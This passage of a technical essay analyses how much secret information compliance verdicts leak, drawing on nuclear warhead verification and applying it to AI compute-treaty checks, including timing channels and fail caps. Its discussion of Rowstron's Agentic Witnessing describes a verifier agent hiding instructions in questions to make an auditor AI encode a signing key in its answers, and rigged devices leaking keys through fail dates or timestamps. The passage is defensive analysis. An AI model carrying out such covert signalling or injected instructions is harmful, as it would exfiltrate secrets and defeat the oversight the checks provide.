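The single-range barrier leaks the isotope because of what the verifier already suspects, even though the barrier treats the two legitimate items almost identically. Suppose the verifier thinks the container is equally likely to hold the legitimate yttrium item or the fake with too much cobalt. A "valid" verdict then points to yttrium and an "invalid" verdict points to cobalt, so a verdict about legitimacy also identifies the isotope.

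The published count rates are enough to work out this case for different ranges, assuming a one-second count:

| n | Accepted counts | Yttrium item passes | Cobalt fake passes | Mutual information | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,461–1,499 | 29% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1,442–1,518 | 55% | 0% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1,403–1,557 | 89% | 0% | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 3.75 | 1,336–1,624 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
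| 8 | 1,172–1,788 | 100% | 82% | 0.10 | 0.24 |

If the accepted range is very narrow, the barrier rejects nearly everything, so the verifier learns little from the verdict about what is inside. As the range widens, the barrier becomes more reliable both at separating the real item from the fake and at identifying the isotope. If the range is so wide that most fakes pass, this verifier again learns little, although one with other suspicions might still learn something.

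The double range leaks more at narrow settings because its ranges are centred on the legitimate items. At n = 0.5 it accepts each item about 51% of the time, compared with 29% for the single range.

These figures also suggest that the Sandia study underestimated the leakage. I* cannot be smaller than the leakage under any particular prior, and this prior alone gives 0.99 bits at n = 3.75 and 0.35 bits at n = 1. The researchers searched numerically for the worst prior, and such a search can miss it. Their plotted results also jump at certain values of n. They attribute the jumps to how the ranges separate or overlap the items, but the pass rates change almost smoothly with n, so the true maximum should as well. One of the paper's tables of pass rates also seems to be shifted by one row. Reinhardt and colleagues' slides describe the model's inputs as notional data, and the study is best read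 as a demonstration of the method.

At the low-leakage settings, the barrier would also often reject legitimate items, about 71% of the time at n = 0.5 and nearly half the time at n = 1. An honest prover would then need many retests, and each retest would give the verifier more to observe.

The last column of the table shows how much the choice of measure matters. The min-capacity is more than twice the mutual information at n = 0.5, but the two are almost equal at n = 3.75. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) left open whether maximal leakage is too cautious in practice or the Shannon measures are too low.

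### Macdonald and Kemp's learning measure

The Sandia metric allows any verifier prior, but averages as though that prior were correct. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, argue that this suits warheads poorly. If the inspector already knew the true distribution of warhead designs, there would be little left to protect.

They have two other objections to entropy. The first is that it measures how certain the inspector is, so it falls even when the inspector becomes convinced of something false, which a prover would hardly call a loss of privacy. The second is that entropy can be negative or undefined for continuous quantities, which makes comparisons awkward. Mutual information does not have this second problem.

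Their alternative measures how much closer the inspector's beliefs move to the truth:

learning = Σ p_true(θ) log2( p1(θ)/p0(θ) )

Here θ is a possible value of the secret, p0 is the inspector's belief before the measurement, and p1 is the belief after it. If the secret has one fixed value, learning is the base-2 logarithm of p1/p0 at that value.

In the 365-day example, a fail on day 100 raises the verifier's probability that the largest run began that day from 0.27% to 2.7%. If the run did begin that day, the verifier learns 3.3 bits. If it began on day 200, the fail was a false alarm that slightly lowered the probability for day 200, and the verifier learns −0.035 bits.

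Averaged over the possible warheads and measurements, learning splits into two parts:

average learning = I(Θ;X) + D( p_true(X) ‖ p0(X) )

Macdonald and Kemp call the mutual information *natural learning*. The prover can calculate it from the true designs and the physics of the measurement, without guessing what the inspector believes. The other term, *corrective learning*, is the divergence between the results that occur and those the inspector expected. It is zero if the inspector's expectations were right and grows as they get worse. Natural learning is therefore a lower bound on the average total, but corrective learning has no general upper bound.

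Researchers tested the learning measure on 10,000 simulated warheads, each described by a single number drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 40. An inspector who began with a uniform prior took up to 100 noisy measurements of each warhead and guessed its number. On average, both the learning measure and entropy tracked the improvement in the guesses. In individual cases, the learning measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the size of the error, compared with 0.45 for entropy. Entropy was better at tracking the inspector's confidence.

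In another simulation, the prover scrambled each result by adding a secret random number. The inspector knew how the numbers were distributed but not their values, and settled on an answer that was wrong by 9.5 on average. Entropy fell almost as it had before, which would suggest a serious leak, but the learning measure also fell in almost every case. This favours the learning measure for a prover who wants to know whether scrambling works. The result is less reassuring for a prover whose rival might later discover the secret numbers and reinterpret the old data.

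### How one bit of capacity allows ten bits of learning

Corrective learning can have no upper bound even though a clean pass-or-fail check has a capacity of 1 bit by either measure, as the 16-band check shows. Suppose the prover's run is in the top band, but the verifier gave that only a 1 in 1,000 chance. When the check fails, the verifier's probability for the truth jumps from 0.001 to 1, so it learns about 10 bits from one verdict. If it had started at 1 in a million, it would have learned about 20.

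Capacity doesn't rule this out because it limits an average weighted by the verifier's prior, which put the chance of a fail at 1 in 1,000. Macdonald and Kemp's average uses the true probabilities, under which the fail was certain.

The prover can use learning to estimate the damage from a verdict, based on its own secret and what it thinks its rival believes. Capacity is easier to negotiate over because both sides can calculate it from the channel table. The prover can't show the verifier how it calculated the learning without revealing the secret.

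Natural learning is also less useful as a lower bound when a secret has only one true value. Macdonald and Kemp note that it is then zero, because someone who knows the true distribution has nothing left to learn. A cluster has one signing key, and its largest run of the year has one start day, so all learning about these secrets is corrective. This learning is still limited, because no probability can rise above 1. A verifier that starts with a uniform prior over 365 start days can learn at most 8.5 bits about the true one, however many verdicts it sees.

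### Retests give the verifier more to observe

Real inspections would need to deal with false alarms, and the obvious way to do so is to retest. In *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence*, Kütt, Philippe and colleagues (2014) worked out how many retests are needed. In their main example, a valid item passes a basic test 95% of the time and an invalid one passes 5% of the time. The prover wants at least 99.9% of valid items declared good, and the verifier wants at most 1% of invalid items declared good. Under the resulting rule, an item is declared good after three passes or bad after four fails, whichever comes first, so no item needs more than six tests.

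A valid item needs 3.2 tests on average. In one simulated inspection, clearing 100 valid items took 313 basic tests. The average rises quickly if fakes are hard to recognize, reaching 17.9 tests per valid item when an invalid item passes half the time.

Kütt and colleagues studied error rates and did not calculate leakage, but it can be calculated from their rule. There are two possible outcomes if the verifier sees only the final declaration, and 35 if it sees every test in order. Suppose the prover has two legitimate warhead designs, one that passes a basic test 95% of the time and one that passes 85% of the time. Both are almost always declared good, so the min-capacity from the design to the final declaration is only 0.008 bits. For the full sequence of tests, it is 0.31 bits, nearly forty times as much, because the second design tends to need more tests.

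Kütt and colleagues note that a barrier hides whether an item failed a test by a large or small margin. Repeated tests can reveal something about that margin, since an item close to the threshold will produce a mix of passes and fails. A prover would do better to keep the retests inside the barrier and release one declaration at a fixed time. A longer measurement might also reduce false alarms without producing extra verdicts, but Kütt and colleagues leave the comparison with repeated measurements to further research.

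*Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) examines a similar problem with numbers instead of verdicts. An X-ray beam passes through a hidden object, and a detector measures the fraction that gets through. A handful of these values cannot reveal the object's shape, but the researchers reconstructed the layers of spheres resembling simplified warheads from 1,030 simulated values with 1% noise. They assumed that the objects were symmetrical and that their centres were known, and they left out the secret foil that the full inspection method uses to disguise the measurements. The result does not provide an estimate of how much a stream of verdicts leaks, because each value also carries much more detail than a pass or fail.

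### Zero-knowledge checks and the work since 2020

Zero-knowledge warhead checks are designed to avoid collecting the secret. Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't tell what that number was because the random marbles hide it.

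In the warhead version, the bags are a trusted reference warhead and the item under inspection, and the marbles are neutron counts. The prover secretly loads the detectors with starting counts that disguise the measurement. If the items match, the verifier should see only the expected total and random noise, but any differences between them show up and may reveal something about the design. The method therefore protects only an honest prover, and even then, a damaged or unusual warhead that doesn't closely match the reference could expose some of its own features.

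Since 2020, much of the published work has focused on building such systems. Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties*, replaced the preloaded detectors with a physical mask. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, found in twenty laboratory trials of a neutron imaging system that the alarm rates for matching or differing items supported their models and procedures. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier from about 500 large analog parts, which inspectors could check one by one. The barrier shows only the neutron counts in agreed time windows, and it distinguished enriched from depleted uranium with high confidence.

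These projects test whether the equipment works and what it hides, but nobody seems to have measured how many bits a working warhead barrier leaks. The field has not agreed on which leakage metric to use or whether there should be a minimum threshold, two questions that Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020) raised in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, the companion to the Sandia study.

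### Applying the warhead results to AI hardware

The same mathematics applies to AI verdicts, which can also reveal secrets other than whether the operator complied. If a verifier believes that a cluster is running either a permitted commercial model or a forbidden military one, a fail verdict would reveal the military project as well as the violation.

The numbers in the Sandia channel table don't apply to data centres, because they come from the physics of radioactive decay and cover only six possible contents. A data centre can run many kinds of software, and nobody has published a comparable table of how often a compliance check would raise a false alarm for each kind of workload. The parties could start one by running harmless test programs together, much as Reinhardt and colleagues suggest measuring a barrier with objects that aren't secret. They would have to update the table whenever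 the software changed, and it might still omit the unusual workloads that matter most.

Retesting may also work less well. Kütt and colleagues considered only random errors, which tend to disappear on a retest. If screening software wrongly fails a new kind of model, it will probably do so on every retest, producing a run of fails that coincides with the new project.

The hardware for an AI check is also harder to trust. Kowitt and colleagues avoided digital chips because inspectors cannot currently rule out hidden circuits among millions of tiny transistors. An AI check that reruns a chatbot's computation has to use digital chips, and a chip with a hidden circuit could make the verdict depend on a signing key or anything else the chip can read. The warhead simulations assume that the barrier follows its stated rule, so they do not quantify this kind of leak.

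## How leakage accumulates over many verdicts

A stream of verdicts leaks at most log2(N) bits, where N is the number of different transcripts it could produce. For a year of daily pass-or-fail verdicts, the limit is 365 bits, enough to leak a 256-bit signing key. A prover can lower this limit considerably by capping the number of fails, or by showing that the verdicts depend only weakly on the secret. If the verifier can also learn from when verdicts arrive, there are more possible transcripts and the limit rises.

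### Counting transcripts

When every check is deterministic, each secret produces exactly one transcript. The whole year then works like a single verdict with a huge number of possible values, and its capacity by either measure is log2 of the number of transcripts that can occur. A stream of n verdicts with k possible values each has at most k^n transcripts, so

leakage ≤ log2(k^n) = n log2 k

With four possible answers, as in Rowstron's prototype, a year of daily verdicts could leak 730 bits.

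The same limit applies when the transcript depends partly on chance. Suppose there are N possible transcripts. Before seeing one, the verifier guesses correctly with probability V(X), the probability of the most likely secret. The probability that a particular secret and a particular transcript occur together is at most the probability of that secret, so each transcript adds at most V(X) to the chance of a correct guess afterwards. With N transcripts, that chance is at most N × V(X), so the min-entropy leakage is at most log2 N. This argument doesn't depend on how the equipment works, so the limit covers false alarms, verdicts that depend on earlier ones, and a device that someone has rigged to send out a key.

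k has to count every verdict the format allows. If a daily check in Cankaya's system covers 20 hashes and the verdict can flag any combination of them as suspicious, there are 2^20 possible verdicts, so the check can leak 20 bits a day instead of one.

Counting takes no account of what the secret is, so it can overstate the leak badly. In the 365-day example, the false alarm rate is 1% on ordinary days and 10% on the day the largest run begins. Four limits apply to what the year's verdicts reveal about that start day:

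| Limit | Bits |
|---|---|
| Number of possible transcripts | 365 |
| Sum of the min-capacities of the single verdicts | 45.4 |
| Number of possible start days | 8.5 |
| Min-capacity calculated for the whole year | 3.3 |

The second row uses a rule for adding up leakage across verdicts. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2020) gives this rule for both mutual information and maximal leakage. If the errors in different verdicts are independent once the secret is fixed, the stream leaks at most the sum of the individual verdicts' leakage. The day 100 verdict has a min-capacity of 0.124 bits, so 365 such verdicts leak at most 45.4 bits.

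The last row comes from comparing each transcript's probability with its probability in a year when every day has a 1% false alarm rate. A transcript is ten times as likely as in that year if the largest run began on a day with a fail. About 97% of such years contain at least one fail, so the largest entries in the columns add up to about 9.8, and log2 9.8 is 3.3 bits. The verifier's chance of naming the start day rises from 0.27% to 2.7%.

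The sum rule fails if the errors are linked. For example, a rigged device could decide its first verdict by a coin toss, then repeat that verdict if a secret bit is 0 and reverse it if the bit is 1. The two verdicts together reveal the bit, but each alone leaks nothing, so a prover who tested them one at a time would find no leak. The limit from counting transcripts still holds, because two pass-or-fail verdicts have four possible transcripts and therefore leak at most 2 bits.

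### When the verifier chooses the questions

Letting the verifier choose each question after seeing the earlier answers doesn't raise the limit. A questioning strategy works like a decision tree in which each answer leads to the next question. If the verifier asks n questions with k possible answers each, the tree has at most k^n paths, and each path is one transcript. The questions add no further transcripts because the strategy and the earlier answers determine them.

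For deterministic systems, Mestel (2019) proved in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that the min-capacity is log2 of the largest number of different outputs the observer could see under any single strategy. Choosing strategies at random gives the observer no advantage, because at least one strategy in the mix must leak as much as the mix does on average.

The proof assumes that the verifier picks its strategy independently of the secret. If a device that can read the secret chooses the questions, its choices can leak information too. Picking one record out of 1,000 to challenge each day could leak almost 10 bits daily, even if every verdict were a pass. Cankaya's design avoids this by having the verifier pick the hashes.

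Adaptive questions don't raise the limit, but they can help a verifier reach it sooner. An example in a presentation of Köpf and Basin's *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* has four possible keys, numbered 1 to 4, and three permitted questions: "Is it 1?", "Is it 1 or 2?" and "Is it 4?" An adaptive attacker starts with "Is it 1 or 2?" After a yes it asks "Is it 1?", and after a no it asks "Is it 4?", so it always finds the key in two questions. An attacker who has to choose both questions in advance can only sort the keys into three groups, which gives log2 3, or 1.58 bits, instead of 2.

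The gap between adaptive and fixed choices can be much wider. In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni imagine a row of envelopes in which one contains a secret bit and each of the others contains the number of that envelope. Someone who reads each envelope before choosing the next needs to open at most two, while someone who must choose the envelopes in advance may have to open nearly all of them.

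Boreale and Pampaloni also proved that for any adaptive strategy with at most l steps, a fixed list that contains each of its possible questions l times reveals at least as much. For a deterministic system, once each is enough. With unlimited questions, adaptive and fixed strategies have the same maximum leakage. A treaty that fixes the questions in advance therefore slows an attacker, but it protects the secret only if the list is short or none of the questions relate to the secret.

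Bounds based on the leakage of each part also exist for adaptive streams. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012) describes such bounds for repeated independent runs and for adaptive composition, where earlier results influence later steps. The column formula directly gives one bound for min-capacity. If the errors are independent, n adaptive questions leak at most n times the min-capacity of the most revealing permitted question.

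### A cap on the number of fails

If most verdicts are passes, most of the 2^365 possible transcripts will never occur. Suppose the stream can show at most three fails in a year. The number of transcripts is then the number of ways to choose zero, one, two or three days out of 365:

1 + 365 + 66,430 + 8,038,030 = 8,104,826

The limit falls from 365 bits to log2 8,104,826, or 22.95 bits. Each fail adds up to 8.5 bits for its date. Three would make about 25.5, but the verifier can't tell the fails apart, so the 6 orders in which three dates could be listed count only once, which takes off 2.6 bits. Other caps give the following limits:

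| Most fails the stream can show in a year | Limit in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 22.95 |
| 5 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 63.2 |

Something has to block transcripts with more than three fails, even if fails are expected to be rare. If each day independently had a 0.1% chance of a fail, the 365-day transcript would have an entropy of only 4.2 bits, and its mutual information with any secret could not exceed that. But this figure is an average that depends on the assumed failure rate, and faulty or rigged equipment could still produce any of the 2^365 transcripts.

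The safest place for a counter is the last device that handles a verdict before the verifier receives it. Espinoza and Smith (2012) proved in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade* that when one channel's output feeds into another, the min-capacity of the pair cannot exceed that of either one. A final relay that can emit only 8,104,826 different transcripts therefore limits the leakage through verdicts to 22.95 bits, even if someone has rigged every computer behind it. The prover must trust the relay to enforce the cap, and the verifier must trust it not to hide failing verdicts before the cap is reached.

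The parties also need a rule for the fourth failure, and the choice affects the count:

| Rule | Possible transcripts | Bits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stream stops after the third fail | 8,104,826 | 22.95 | No verdicts for the rest of the year |
| The stream stops after showing a fourth fail | 735,546,541 | 29.45 | Costs 6.5 more bits |
| Later fails appear as passes | 8,104,826 | 22.95 | Passes after the third fail are worthless |
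| Later fails appear as passes, with a yes-or-no correction at the end of the year | 16,076,790 | 23.94 | The verifier may wait months to learn of a violation |

Reporting later fails as passes would defeat the treaty's purpose, since a prover could break the rule freely after its third fail. Stopping after the third fail makes more sense if the parties have agreed on what happens next, such as an inspection. The inspection will reveal more information, which the 22.95 bits do not include.

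A low cap is practical only if false alarms are very rare. At the 1% rate in the 365-day example, a compliant prover would have more than three fails in about half of all years. At 0.1%, this would happen about once in 1,800 years. Reducing false alarms therefore makes a tight cap on the whole stream practical, in addition to cutting the leakage of each verdict.

### Fixed and changing secrets

A fixed secret with M possible values, such as a signing key that stays the same for years, can leak at most log2 M bits, however many verdicts the verifier collects. If the secret changes over time, as a cluster's workload may every month, each change adds new information that later verdicts can reveal.

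Honest checks with random errors often leak much less about a fixed secret than the number of possible transcripts allows. Suppose the secret affects the chance of a fail, but that chance is the same every day and daily errors are independent. Then only the total number of fails carries information about the secret. A year has 366 possible totals, from 0 to 365, so the verdicts leak at most log2 366, or 8.5 bits, even about a 256-bit key. Summing the largest probability each total could have, then taking log2 of the sum, gives a tighter limit of 4.6 bits. A rigged device could still leak the whole key in a year by encoding it in the dates of the fails.

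The leakage about a fixed secret eventually levels off. *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks* (Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, 2014) considers an attacker who watches a system run many times with the same secret and then makes one guess. The attacker cannot distinguish secrets that have identical rows in the channel table. If grouping such secrets together gives K groups, the min-entropy leakage cannot exceed log2 K, however many runs the attacker watches.

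They applied this to a device with a 1,024-bit key, whose running time an attacker can measure. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know the messages and that the running time for any given message depends only on how many of the key's bits are 1. There are 1,025 possible counts, so even unlimited measurements leak at most 10.001 bits. If the running time also depended on where the 1s were, there would be more groups of keys and the limit would be higher.

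For a compliance check, suppose that a cluster either does or doesn't host a military model, and the verifier considers both equally likely. The military model never breaks the rule, but it raises the daily false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. The verifier's knowledge grows as follows:

| Verdicts | Chance of a correct guess | Leakage in bits | Sum of single-verdict leakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.014 | 0.014 |
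| 30 | 59.7% | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 365 | 79% | 0.66 | 5.2 |
| 1,825 (five years) | 96% | 0.95 | 26.2 |

One verdict reveals almost nothing about the secret, but five years of verdicts nearly determine it. Adding up the single-verdict leakages gives 26.2 bits, even though a yes-or-no secret holds at most one bit. The sum is too high because later verdicts mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

Wu and colleagues proved that the gap between the leakage and its ceiling shrinks exponentially as verdicts accumulate. The rate depends on the *Chernoff information* between the two rows of the channel table that are hardest to tell apart:

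Chernoff information = −min over λ from 0 to 1 of log2 Σ p(y)^λ q(y)^(1−λ)

Here p and q are the two rows, and y runs over the possible verdicts. For false alarm rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 0.00126 bits per verdict, so in the long run the gap halves about every 800 days. For rates of 1% and 10%, it halves about every 27 days. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) extended the result to min-entropy leakage, g-leakage and many other measures. However, the theorem gives a long-run rate, and the bounds in Wu and colleagues' proof can be far apart for moderate numbers of observations. A prover who wants the leakage after one year should therefore calculate it directly, as in the table.

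On average, more verdicts never reduce the leakage, but a particular verdict can leave the verifier less certain than before. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a survey about criminal records in which one answer in six is reversed at random. If half the people surveyed have a record, a "no" leaves the reader 5/6 sure that the person has none. If a second, independently scrambled answer from the same person is "yes", the two cancel and the reader is back at even odds.

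Now suppose the military question has a new answer every month, unrelated to the last. Each month's thirty verdicts leak 0.26 bits about that month's answer. Leakage about independent secrets adds up, so the total is 3.1 bits after 12 months and 31 bits after ten years. The verifier's chance of guessing all 12 answers in a year correctly rises from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 490. If the workload changed only slightly from month to month, the total would be lower, because old verdicts would already have revealed part of the new answer.

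Changing a secret regularly can still protect it. If the prover replaces its 256-bit signing key every 30 days, even a rigged stream of daily pass-or-fail verdicts can leak at most 30 bits about each key, leaving at least 226 unknown. The stream might leak more in total over the year, but no single key would be in danger. The prover cannot protect fixed facts this way, such as when a project began or how large a model is.

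A verdict may also influence the next secret. After a false alarm, the prover might postpone a large run, so the verdict would be correlated with a workload that didn't exist when the verdict was issued. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) argues that only the flow from secrets to observations is leakage, and proposes *directed information*, which separates this flow from the feedback in the other direction. A prover might still care if its rival could predict its reaction to a verdict. The limit from counting transcripts holds whether or not the feedback counts as leakage, since it applies to any secret, however it is correlated with the verdicts.

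### Logarithmic and linear growth

The cap of three fails limits leakage much more if it covers the whole decade than if it resets each year. If the prover's stream can show only three fails in ten years, it can leak at most 32.9 bits, only about 10 more than the limit for one year. If the counter resets every January, the limit grows by 22.95 bits a year and reaches 229.5 bits after ten years. A rigged stream could then leak a 256-bit key within 12 years.

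Mestel showed that leakage can grow in only two ways in deterministic systems that have a finite number of internal states and in which two parties act in turn or at the same time over many steps. The largest possible leakage after n steps either grows in proportion to n or grows no faster than a multiple of log n, and in the second case it may stop growing completely. Intermediate rates, such as growth with the square root of n, are impossible. An algorithm can determine which pattern a given design follows in time polynomial in the size of its description.

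One of Mestel's examples is a scheduler for a resource that Alice and Bob share. Bob has priority until Alice asks for the resource. She then keeps it until she first stops using it, and after that Bob has priority permanently. Alice can send Bob a message only by choosing when to start and when to stop. There are about n²/2 ways to do this in n steps, so the leakage grows like 2 log2 n. Over 365 steps it is about 16 bits, nearly the same as for a stream with at most two fails. A system that relays Alice's messages to Bob can leak one bit at every step.

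Mestel suggests that linear growth is "dangerous" and logarithmic growth usually "safe". Linear growth gives an attacker an exponential advantage over guessing blindly, while logarithmic growth gives only a polynomial one. This distinction is helpful for a 256-bit key but much less reassuring for a secret such as the start day, which holds only 8.5 bits and could leak completely under a logarithmic limit. Mestel also notes that the exact leakage over a fixed period sometimes matters more than the growth rate. This will normally be true of a treaty with yearly accounting.

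The theorem does not cover systems whose behaviour is partly random or systems with more than two parties. Mestel left both as open problems. Real compliance checks will have false alarms and may include a third party's computer, so negotiators could use Mestel's algorithm on the rules for releasing verdicts but not on the whole inspection system.

### The 80-bit limit in Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron's limit of 80 bits per session comes from counting the possible sequences of answers, since 40 questions with four possible answers each allow 4^40 = 2^80 sequences. Before each session, the prover signs a ticket that sets the maximum number of questions, and the auditor enforces it by counting the questions and refusing to exceed it. The verifier is an AI agent that chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

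In the test on 21 papers' code, the prototype had to judge five things about each codebase, including whether it did what the paper described and seemed complete. The verifier agent broke these into simpler questions and asked the auditor between 23 and 54 per codebase, with an average of 38. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions. If each audit had to fit into one session, a limit of 40 would have cut those seven short, while a limit of 54 would have raised the possible leakage to 108 bits. So even an honest verifier may want to ask more questions than the prover would like to allow.

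On the two points that compared the code with its paper, 37 of the 42 answers were yes when the paper was the right one, and Rowstron checked the other five and judged them correct. With a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were no. The other three points concerned only the code, so the choice of paper should not have mattered, but 18 of those 63 answers changed. Answers to borderline questions are evidently somewhat random. This reduces what one answer reveals, but a verifier who can ask again in another session can average out some of the randomness.

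Rowstron also ran the prototype on its own code. The audit correctly reported that an early version lacked the question limit described in the draft paper. The tests used an emulated enclave instead of a real one, so they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could tamper with the counter.

According to Rowstron, the limit makes it infeasible to reconstruct a 256-bit key. This is true for a single session, since 80 bits would leave 176 unknown. But three sessions allow 240 bits, and a computer can quickly find the other 16 by trying all 65,536 remaining keys against the matching public key. Four sessions allow 320 bits, which is enough to leak the whole key without any search.

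To learn 2 bits per question, the verifier would have to get the auditor to use all four answers as a code, perhaps by hiding instructions in its questions. Plain true-or-false questions about the key yield 1 bit each, so the same attack would take six sessions to reach 240 bits. Neither version would take long, since the 21 audits lasted between 20 and 85 minutes each.

The 80-bit limit therefore protects a long-lived secret only if the question count carries over from one session to the next. The auditor can't keep this count because Rowstron designed it without memory between sessions, so that an attack in one could not affect another. The prover could keep it, since it issues the tickets and can refuse to sign more. The verifier would need its own count in case the prover falsely claimed that the allowance had run out. Both sides could keep count by adding up the signed records of questions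 that the prototype already produces.

The running total also has to be kept per secret. If the prover releases a new version of its code with the same key, the old count should carry over. If two allied states each have their own allowance of 80 bits, they can pool their answers and learn up to 160 bits.

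## Counting the bits in timing, silence and faults

Rowstron's limit of 80 bits per session counts only the answers, but the verifier also sees when each answer arrives. In the test audits, answers typically came within a minute or two. If an answer can arrive at any second in a two-minute window, its arrival time has 120 possible values and can carry log2 120 = 6.9 bits. Over 40 questions that is 276 bits, more than three times the limit on the answers and enough to leak a 256-bit key. Rowstron suggests giving every response the same delay, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not implement this. At that pace, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

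### How many arrival times there are

A daily verdict that can arrive at any second within one hour has 3,600 possible arrival times, so its timing can carry log2 3,600 = 11.8 bits, in addition to the 1 bit in a pass or fail. Over 365 days, the timing can carry up to 4,312 bits and the whole transcript up to 4,677. The method for counting transcripts is the same as before, but with 7,200 possible observations a day instead of two.

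Each thousandfold improvement in clock precision raises the limit by about 10 bits per verdict, so timing to the millisecond could carry 21.8 bits. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of an event can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information. To limit this leak, the prover has to control when verdicts leave. Asking the verifier to round its measurements wouldn't work, because the verifier chooses its own clock.

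A timestamp written inside the message is a separate risk. If a device stamps each verdict to the nanosecond but the prover can confirm the time only to the nearest second, the device can encode any data in the last nine digits. Those digits hold 29.9 bits per verdict, or nearly 11,000 bits a year. Cankaya keeps timestamps out of the network tap's output for this reason, and the same argument applies to verdicts. The arrival time is still visible when the timestamp is left out.

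### What an honest check's timing reveals

The limit of 4,312 bits applies even if someone has rigged the equipment to control when its verdicts arrive. A check that hasn't been rigged leaks through timing only if its running time depends on the secret. Each verdict then reveals much less, though the leak can still be large enough to matter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check's duration varies from day to day along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and that the check takes 5 minutes longer on average if the cluster hosts a military model. A verifier that considers both possibilities equally likely can guess correctly 69% of the time after seeing one arrival time, which is a min-entropy leakage of 0.47 bits. After ten verdicts with independent variations, it can guess correctly 94% of the time. The verifier in the earlier example, which had only false alarms as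 a clue, needed five years to reach 96%.

One remedy is to write software whose running time doesn't depend on the secret, which cryptographers call constant-time code. This is hard even for small, heavily studied programs. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, found that academia and industry use "constant time" to mean different things. The paper also reports a leak in how software loads private keys, a step outside the core cryptographic routines, and confirms it in OpenSSL and BoringSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries. A compliance check that reruns an AI model and screens the results is much more complicated, so it is probably easier to control when the verdict is released than how long the check takes.

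### Verdicts of unequal duration

Some streams have no fixed daily window. If each check starts as soon as the previous one ends, quick checks leave time for more verdicts, so the useful measure is bits per hour instead of bits per verdict. Claude Shannon worked out the capacity of such a stream in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), using telegraph signals of different lengths.

Suppose one verdict takes one second and another takes two. Let N(t) be the number of different sequences that fill exactly t seconds. Each sequence ends with either a one-second verdict or a two-second verdict, so

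N(t) = N(t−1) + N(t−2)

The numbers run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and the ratio between neighbours approaches 1.618. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of sequences by about 1.618, and the capacity is log2 1.618 = 0.694 bits per second. For signals with durations t1, t2 and so on, Shannon's general rule is

capacity = log2 W, where W is the positive solution of Σ W^(−ti) = 1

The formula assumes that the observer can tell every signal apart without error. If a verdict could take either one hour or two, the capacity would be 0.694 bits per hour, or about 6,080 bits a year. If a verdict of either length could also be a pass or a fail, there would be four signals, and the capacity would rise to 1.45 bits per hour.

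*Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) covers channels like this, in which signals differ only in how long they take. *Finite-State Noiseless Covert Channels* (Millen, 1989) extends Shannon's method to systems in which earlier events determine what can happen next. In a compliance stream, for example, a check might normally take one hour but take two hours after a fail. The capacity is then the same as if every fail took two hours, again 0.694 bits per hour. Without this rule, hourly passes and fails could carry 1 bit per hour.

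### Random delay

Random delays make arrival times harder to interpret, but they don't reduce the capacity to zero. For such cases, *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) divides the mutual information per signal by the average time per signal and takes the maximum over all mixes of signals as the capacity. Suppose random delay makes a one-hour verdict look like a two-hour verdict 10% of the time, and the reverse equally often. If the average time is calculated from the durations the verifier sees, the capacity falls from 0.694 to 0.36 bits per hour, which is still more than 3,000 bits a year.

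Anantharam and Verdú (1996) found a more general result in *Bits through Queues*. They considered a queue with one server, where each item waits its turn and then takes a random time to process. The sender controls when items enter, and the observer sees when they leave. If processing times follow an exponential distribution (short times are common and long ones increasingly rare) and the server can process μ items per hour on average, then

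capacity = μ/e nats per hour, or about 0.53 μ bits per hour

No other distribution of processing times with the same average gives a lower capacity. Even with this distribution and an average processing time of one hour, a rigged sender could transmit up to about 4,650 bits a year.

The sender in that calculation can send items at any rate. If items leave at an average rate of λ per hour, with λ below μ, the limit is λ log2(μ/λ) bits per hour. With an average of one verdict a day and an average processing time of one hour, the limit is log2 24, or 4.6 bits per verdict, which is about 1,670 bits a year. The average processing time would have to be 12 hours to lower the limit to 1 bit per verdict.

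Random delay is more useful against accidental differences in timing, but it mostly postpones the leak. In the military model example, suppose the prover adds an independent delay with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. One arrival time then gives the verifier only a 53% chance of guessing correctly. But by averaging arrival times over a year, the verifier can reach 94% accuracy, which took ten days without the added delay. The added delay would also have to average about an hour and a half, because the prover cannot release a verdict before the check has finished.

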